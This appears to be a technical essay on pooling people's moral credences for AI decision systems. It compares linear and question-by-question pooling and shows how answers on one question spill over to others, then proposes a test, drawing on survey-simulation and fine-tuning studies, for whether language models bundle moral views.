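Suppose an act gains 1 unit of value if A and B are both true, gains nothing otherwise, and loses 0.28 units either way. Its interaction term is 1. The linear pool gives the act an expected value of 0.31 − 0.28 = 0.03, so the system goes ahead. The question-by-question pool gives 0.2475 − 0.28, or about −0.03, so the system declines. I chose the loss of 0.28 to produce this disagreement. If the loss were below 0.2475 or above 0.31, the two pools would agree.

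The two pooling methods can disagree much more when an act depends on many questions. Suppose two camps have equal weight, one with credence 0.8 in each of five claims and the other with credence 0.2 in each, and both treat the claims as unrelated. An act that succeeds only if all five claims are true has a 16% chance of success under linear pooling and a 3% chance under question-by-question pooling.

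Real moral questions interact. MacAskill (2019) used such interactions in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* to argue against quick conclusions from moral uncertainty, such as that anyone with reasonable doubts about eating meat should be vegetarian. In their later book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of a restricted diet, which takes time and money that could go to people in extreme poverty. An extra $1.53 a week over forty years would add up to what was then the estimated cost of saving a life. What someone should eat therefore depends both on whether animals matter and on whether there is a duty to donate.

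MacAskill and colleagues describe the outcomes in words. To get numbers, let a significant wrong count as −10, a moderate wrong as −5, a mild wrong as −2 and a mild personal loss as −1.

| | Animals matter, duty to donate | Only animals matter | Only a duty to donate | Neither | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Eat vegetarian | −2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 7 |
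| Eat whatever is cheapest and donate | 0 | −5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Suppose the pooled credences are 0.55 that animals matter and 0.45 that there is a duty to donate, with the same covariance of 0.0625 as before. Question-by-question pooling gives expected values of −7.53, −2.77 and −1.76, in the order of the table. Linear pooling gives −6.90, −2.33 and −1.51. Eating cheaply and donating is the best option under both methods.

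No correlation could change that choice. Eating vegetarian gains on the best option by three times the covariance, because their interaction terms are 7 and 4. With these pooled credences the covariance can't exceed 0.2025, so the gain is at most 0.61, too little to close the gap of 1.01. Results like this are probably common, because the choice of pool matters only when the interaction is large and the decision is close.

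### Limits on the chance of a serious wrong

Some systems may not maximise expected value. A cautious designer might forbid any plan with more than a certain chance of involving a serious wrong. Under such a rule, the joint credence matters even if the stakes are additive.

Suppose a government budget subsidises animal farming and also pays for executions. The budget involves a serious wrong if at least one of A and B is true. The credence that it does is ā + b̄ minus the joint credence, which is 0.69 under linear pooling and 0.7525 under question-by-question pooling. If the system rejects budgets for which this credence exceeds 0.70, it would approve this one under linear pooling and reject it under question-by-question pooling. The positive correlation lowers the credence that at least one of the two is wrong but raises the credence that both are, so linear pooling would make a system more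 cautious if its designer mainly wanted to avoid several wrongs at once.

A limit of 70% is far too permissive, but the effect can be greater at lower limits. Suppose a plan involves twenty practices, and for each one 5% of people are certain that it is seriously wrong while everyone else is certain that it isn't. Question-by-question pooling gives a 64% chance that at least one practice is wrong. Linear pooling gives 5% if the same people object to all twenty practices, and 100% if a different 5% object to each.

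When everyone is certain, the linear pool's credence that something in the plan is wrong equals the share of people who object to something in it. That could be a sensible measure of how much of the population a plan offends, but it is strange as a probability of wrongdoing, because twenty practices can together stay under a 10% limit just because the same small group objects to all of them.

### How one answer spreads to the next

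Spillover can affect even a decision about a single question. Take the two equal camps with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in every claim, and suppose that someone settles one claim in camp 1's favour. By Raiffa's theorem, camp 1's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.80, so the pooled credence in the next claim becomes

0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The third column of the table shows what happens as more claims turn out the same way. The last column assumes a credence of only 0.2 that being right carries over from one question to the others.

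| Claims settled for camp 1 | Camp 1's weight | Pooled credence in the next claim | The same, with a carryover of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

After three answers, the system has practically adopted camp 1's views on everything else. If a ban on farming is worth 1 when A is true and −1 when A is false, the system starts out indifferent between the ban and doing nothing. The three answers raise the ban's expected value to 0.58, although none of them was about animals.

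Even an inconclusive argument for B raises the system's credence in A. If the argument moves the credence in B from 0.5 to 0.7, the credence in A rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. A long series of such arguments, each too weak to attract attention, could have the same effect as a few decisive ones.

The system would also have a reason to investigate B before deciding about A, much like the meteorologists who would pay to see a coin toss. Settling B would give the ban an expected value of either 0.36 or −0.36, with equal probability. The system would accept the ban in the first case and do nothing in the second, so it would expect to gain 0.18 from learning the answer to B, which everyone in both camps considers irrelevant to A.

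None of this happens while the credences stay fixed, as they do for Ecoffet and Lehman's agents. But Ecoffet and Lehman call letting an agent revise its own credences from experience an ambitious and interesting direction for research. *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) also goes beyond single decisions, to a decision-maker who updates on earlier moral observations. A designer who follows these suggestions and starts from credences pooled from people's opinions will have to deal with spillover.

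### Learning or distortion?

Spillover between two questions is reasonable if a common principle answers both. Someone who becomes more confident in consequentialism because of what it implies about farming should also take more seriously what it implies about punishment. A class or culture in the other proposals may have no such principle behind its views, in which case spillover from one view to another is a distortion.

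Even if moral competence does carry over from one question to another, the linear pool shifts weight quickly. A camp with no special insight has a one in eight chance of being right about all three of three questions by luck. After such a record, the pool gives that camp 98% of the weight, because linear pooling implies that being right always carries over.

The order in which questions are settled can also mislead the system for a while. Suppose each camp is right about five of ten questions, but the first three to be settled favour camp 1. The system will then lean heavily towards camp 1 on the other seven, of which camp 1 is right about only two. Later answers would correct this, but the easiest moral questions may be settled years before the hard ones, and the system has to act in the meantime.

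A developer may forbid a system to assist with executions because of the law or the company's reputation, rather than because of a moral discovery. If an engineer implements this rule by setting the credence in B to 1 and updating the rest of the pool, the system will also become more opposed to farming. Removing the forbidden acts from the system's list of options enforces the rule without changing its credences.

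*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a defence of pooling rules against complaints of inconsistency, on the grounds that pooled credences aren't any individual's beliefs and so needn't behave as an individual's would. This defence is fair when the pool is a statistical summary, but much weaker when a machine acts on the pool, because the machine then uses those credences as a person uses beliefs.

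### Safeguards

A pooler should give the system's operators the joint credences along with the individual ones, and say how much of each covariance comes from connections that people draw themselves. Otherwise the operators can't tell why a decision depends on a combination of answers. If the system updates its credences, they also need to see each group's current weight. A rise in one group's weight from 0.50 to 0.94 after two unrelated questions is much easier to notice than small changes in many credences.

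Where members still consider two questions unrelated after reflection, the system should keep them independent both in the original pool and after it learns something. An answer to B would then change the credence in A only through a connection the members agree on, or through a carryover that the designers have stated and defended. The list of protected independencies must be precise. Pennock and Wellman distinguish questions that are independent outright from those that are independent only given the answers to others, and a system that confuses the two could remove a connection that people accept.

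The third safeguard is to compare decisions under linear and question-by-question pooling. The system should repeat the comparison after each update, when spillover may also have changed the credences on individual questions.

When a decision depends on two questions, a system that maximises expected value without rescaling can sometimes skip the full joint analysis. The covariance between two yes-or-no claims always lies between -0.25 and 0.25. So if the best option under question-by-question pooling leads each alternative by more than a quarter of the absolute difference between their interaction terms, it is also best under linear pooling, and the system can act on it. If the lead is smaller and the two pooling methods lead to different choices, the system should refer the decision to a person and report the covariance that causes the difference.

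## How to test a language model for bundled moral views

Developers train a language model to predict text from many authors who disagree. The model may therefore have learned the same correlation between A (raising animals for food is wrong) and B (the death penalty is always wrong) that averaging would create, even though nobody gives it credences in either claim or averages anyone's opinions. One can test for this by checking whether a statement about A changes the model's answers about B.

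### Why predicting many authors resembles pooling

During training, the model gives each possible next word a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If several groups of authors wrote the text, these frequencies are an average of the groups' own frequencies, weighted by each group's share of the text. The best predictions are therefore a linear pool of the groups' frequencies.

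Suppose the two camps wrote equal amounts, and each author affirms a claim with a probability equal to their credence in it. Camp 1 has credences of 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B, and camp 2 has credences of 0.3 and 0.2. At the start of a document, the best predictor assigns a probability of 0.45 to the author affirming B. If the document affirms A, there is a 73% chance that someone in camp 1 wrote it, and the probability that the author affirms B rises to 0.56. If the document denies A, that probability falls to 0.31. The linear pool gave the same numbers because Raiffa's formula describes both calculations.

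Moral views are probably more strongly bundled in real text than in people's credences. Someone with credence 0.7 in B will usually write that the death penalty is wrong, rather than arguing the opposite 30% of the time. Text also weights people's views by how much they write. If those who write most about politics resemble Converse's congressional candidates more than his sample of the public, their opinions will be more strongly correlated than the public's.

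In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that models predict text partly by inferring what kind of author produced it. He illustrated this with 10,000 artificial documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. A third of the authors drew on one set of propositions, a third on another set, and a third on both. He trained a small neural network on the documents without author labels. Of the documents it then generated, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through a document.

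These authors choose each proposition independently of the last, so all correlation within documents comes from differences between authors. If the two sets of propositions are the same size and don't overlap, the probability that the next proposition comes from the first set rises from 0.50 to 0.83 after one proposition from that set.

Some evidence suggests that larger models also treat opinions as clues to who a person is. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), models predicted people's views on philosophical topics with 52.0% accuracy when given no information about the person, 58.2% when given some of the person's other opinions, 58.4% when given demographic information, and 59.7% when given both. The opinions and demographics seem to have given the models much the same information, though the differences are small and gains in accuracy needn't add up even when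 two kinds of information don't overlap.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Andreas says there is no reason to expect a model that has learned from people who disagree to encode, as a whole, a belief about any given proposition. It can represent the beliefs of whichever author it is currently imitating. If someone asks it about B with no context, the answer may be only a guess at what an unspecified speaker believes.

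Most people also use models that have been further trained to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. This training can remove most of the disagreement among the voices a model averages. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, asked the assistant model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct nine political questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9. On eight of them, the model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number. Averaging creates no correlation between questions on which every voice gives the same answer, so an assistant could show no spillover when answering as itself but a great deal when asked to answer as other people.

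The assistant's character may still have its own bundle of moral views. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and others that the opinions of OpenAI's assistant models were closer to those of the groups the company's human raters came from. If that is typical, assistant training replaces a broad mixture with a narrower one.

The most important distinction is between predicting a speaker's views and taking a stance. When asked what an opponent of animal farming probably thinks about executions, the model should use any correlation between the two views that exists among people. But if it let that correlation affect its answer to whether executions are wrong, it would be treating a fact about who agrees with whom as a moral reason.

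### Simulated people are too consistent

Most of the relevant experiments ask models to answer surveys as particular people. Early results were encouraging. Shi and Haupt (*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, 2026) credit Argyle and others with showing that GPT-3 could reproduce complex correlations between Americans' political attitudes. But Williams and colleagues report that the 2023 study by Santurkar and others and a 2024 study by Bisbee and others found too little variety among simulated members of the same group.

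In the most recent comparison, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys and asked the models to answer as those people. The table shows the results as multiples of the human figures, with ranges across surveys.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
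|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The issues included climate policy and veterans' health care in one survey, and abortion, guns and free speech in another. None concerned farm animals.

For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers drew each answer separately, given the respondent's profile. Each simulated person's answers are therefore independent of one another, and all of the correlation comes from differences between simulated people. The result is a linear pool of personas. Its correlations are too strong because party determines the personas' answers more completely than it determines real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a person's questions at once, so its earlier answers may have influenced later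 ones. Its higher figure also comes from only one survey.

Some remedies hide this excess without fixing it, because they also make the simulated people less consistent. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, lowered the correlations, as did adding life stories or telling the model to avoid party stereotypes. With these remedies, Qwen's simulated respondents changed sides on an issue 15% to 18% of the time. On one survey, real respondents did so 8% of the time when they answered again ten days later. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each persona stable differences from its party's position, such as being more conservative than other Democrats on taxes. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, this one came closest to the human correlations for both Qwen and Gemma on all three surveys.

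Shi and Haupt simulated 277 philosophers with seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Real philosophers' answers to a typical question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. The models also relied heavily on professional labels. In the full 2020 PhilPapers survey, the strongest correlation between a philosopher's background and a view was 0.29. GPT-5.1 produced a correlation of 0.93 between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding a biological view of personal identity. Capital punishment was among the five questions on which the models did worst.

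They also found that the pattern of correlations between questions barely resembled the human one. This finding is less secure because the real philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered. If they skipped questions at random, only about ten of them answered both questions in a typical pair. Correlations based on ten people are so noisy that even a perfect simulation would match them poorly.

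Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, came closest to asking about A and then B. They collected 376 Americans' opinions on 64 statements. Then, for every pair of statements and every possible answer to the first, they told GPT-4o, now an old model, how a hypothetical person had answered the first and asked it to predict that person's answer to the second. The model's correlations rose and fell with the human ones (r = 0.77), even when the two statements had little wording or subject matter in common (r = 0.72). But the model's correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the human ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76.

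Part of this exaggeration could come from the method. GPT-4o gave its single best guess each time, and best guesses leave out the variation between people who gave the same first answer. Suppose people's average answer to the second statement rises in equal steps from 2.2 to 3.0 as their answer to the first goes from 1 to 5. If both sets of answers are equally spread out, the human correlation is only 0.2. A perfect predictor that rounds these averages would answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which has a correlation of 0.87 with the first answers. Measuring how much the prediction changes with the first answer is therefore better than correlating best guesses.

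Other studies mostly find that models reproduce which opinions go together but get the strength of the links wrong. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), models told to hold particular values reproduced quite well how values relate to each other in humans. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and sharing it. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared over 500 physicists and philosophers of science with simulated ones, and found that the simulated ones had similar views on average but gave more coherent answers.

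Williams and colleagues report less positive results. They compared the correlations between people's answers to 193 World Values Survey questions with those in answers from a small model, Phi-3, and from a set of models trained on posts from different groups on Reddit. The Reddit models matched the human answers to individual questions better than Phi-3 did, but neither matched the human correlations. The study calculated these correlations from the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives, so they provide little evidence about whether opinions go together within one person.

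### Training on one topic can change answers on another

Simulated surveys show how a model predicts other people would answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can show whether changing the model's answers on one question also changes its answers on others.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, followed up a 2024 finding of this kind by Chen and others. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on right-leaning answers about one topic at a time, then scored the models' positions on other topics from −1 (left) to 1 (right). For Llama-3.1-8B, their measure of movement on the other topics was 0.85 after training on crime and 0.50 after gender.

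They also looked for the parts of each model responsible. About 4% of its units changed strongly whatever the topic, and under 1% changed only for a particular topic. Copying the first group's activity from a right-leaning model into the original moved its answers to the right on all topics. Freezing those units during fine-tuning reduced the movement on other topics. (The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, but for Llama-3.1-8B this seems to be the average drop of 0.21 on the scale. Relative to the starting values, it is about a third.)

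A pool of authors would behave in much the same way. Training on right-leaning answers about crime would give more weight to authors who write such answers, and therefore to their views on the economy. But the training answers were deliberately partisan, and the prompts asked the models to write from a political perspective, which may have encouraged them to answer as members of a party. Some topics, such as race and crime, also overlap.

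Terry used a subtler cue. He fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen model on just under 100 examples each, training one to name teams from the American South as its favourites and the other to name teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. The political answers of both copies changed considerably, but in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. Each copy sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model had almost always given 9.

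The coastal copy's results rule out the explanation that this was conservatism learned from sports teams. Someone who had trained only the Southern copy could have drawn that conclusion. Terry suggests that the models may instead have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. A test therefore needs an opposite version of every cue, because a change in B after A means little if B changes in the same way after not-A.

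Still, fine-tuning sometimes seems to change the kind of author a model imitates. Terry describes an experiment by Betley and others in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it act as if it lived then in other contexts too.

### A test for spillover

Survey-style tests rarely look for this effect. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that took correlations between questions into account, and proposes a measure that does. The main quantity needed here is the gap:

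gap = (probability of affirming B after A) − (probability of affirming B after not-A).

In a linear pool whose members treat the claims as independent, the gap equals the between-person covariance divided by ā(1 − ā). For the two camps it is 0.25. The following procedure measures it in a model:

1. Choose several pairs of claims. Besides A and B, include a pair that people's answers strongly connect, a pair they hardly connect at all, and a pair with an obvious logical link. A model that shows no gap on the last pair probably isn't using the first statement.
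2. Ask about B alone, after A, and after not-A, each time in a new conversation. Use the probabilities of the possible answers if the model provides them. Otherwise, about 400 answers in each condition are enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points reliably when answers are evenly split.
3. Ask in three ways. First, say that an unnamed person believes A and ask what that person thinks about B. Then ask the model to suppose that A is true, without mentioning anyone who believes it, and say whether B is true. Finally, have the user endorse A before asking the model for its own view of B. A gap in this last version may just reflect a wish to agree with the user.
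4. Vary the wording and the order of the answer options, and ask about B before A as well. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), political test scores can change substantially with the answer format, and some survey answers become statistically random after a correction for option order.
5. Have the model write a short argument or give practical advice about B, and score the position it takes. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that assistant training changed the values models expressed in questionnaires and those measured from generation probabilities in different ways.
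6. Compare the gap for the unnamed person with the gap among real people who answered the same questions. For a model simulating philosophers, the earlier figures on abortion and genetic engineering, with answers counted as certainties, imply a gap of about 0.44.

If there is a gap, the next step is to find its cause. The model may be inferring a type of speaker, responding to a moral connection between the questions, or repeating its previous answer. Changing the first statement can help to separate these explanations.

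| Change to the first statement | Inferring a speaker | Moral connection | Repeating an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person opposes farming only because of its effect on the climate | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
| The model already knows the person's party and religion | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Agreeing with the statement now means rejecting A | Gap keeps its sign | Gap keeps its sign | Gap changes sign |

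The first row works because harm to the climate has no obvious bearing on executions, although concern about it may suggest a lot about a person's politics. If the person instead opposed farming because all deliberate killing is wrong, there would be a good reason to connect the claims. The second row corresponds to fixing the weights in a pool. In the two-camp example, at least, A gives no further information about B once the person's camp is known. Real profiles never fully determine someone's camp, so the gap should shrink but not disappear.

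The profile shouldn't contain the answer either. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), one test question is whether men make better political leaders than women, and the profile includes a values index calculated partly from the answer.

Another useful check is to change the population. For example, the correlation between people's views on abortion and the death penalty seems to differ in sign between American Catholics and people with no religion. If the sign of the model's gap changes when the unnamed person is described as Catholic, that suggests the model is using facts about groups. If the sign also changes when the model only supposes that abortion is wrong, in a conversation that happens to mention Catholics, those facts are influencing its stance.

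Asking the model to explain its answers is less useful. When Terry asked his fine-tuned models to justify their unusual answers, some gave coherent defences, but others contradicted the answer or wrote nonsense. A safer method is to have people who haven't seen the results judge whether any argument connects the two claims.

### What a gap would not show

A gap in the unnamed-person version isn't a fault in itself if it is about as large as the gap among humans. A gap is more worrying when the model is only supposing that A is true and nobody can find an argument linking A to B. Even then, the gap wouldn't show that the model has credences in A and B, or that it would act on the connection when given tools and a task.

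It also would not show that pooling caused the gap. Much of the training text describes political camps, in newspaper articles, textbooks and jokes. A model could learn from this text that opponents of animal farming tend to oppose executions, even if its training data included nothing written by them. Assistant training could also add a correlation if the raters shared a political outlook.

No published study appears to have tested the pooling explanation directly. Andreas came closest, since he knew exactly which authors his network had learned from. He tested whether the network could identify and imitate those authors, but did not measure spillover between moral questions.

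A direct test could extend his experiment. Researchers would write two sets of documents with the same share of authors affirming A and the same share affirming B. The first set would bundle the authors' views as in the two camps, and the second would shuffle the views on B among the authors. Neither set would mention what kinds of people hold which views. If the pooling explanation is right, a model trained on the first set should have a gap of about 0.25, and one trained on the second should have almost none. If camp 1 wrote 90% of the first set instead of half, the gap should fall to about 0.12. The researchers could then train both models to answer as a single assistant and measure how much of the gap remains when the assistant gives its own view.
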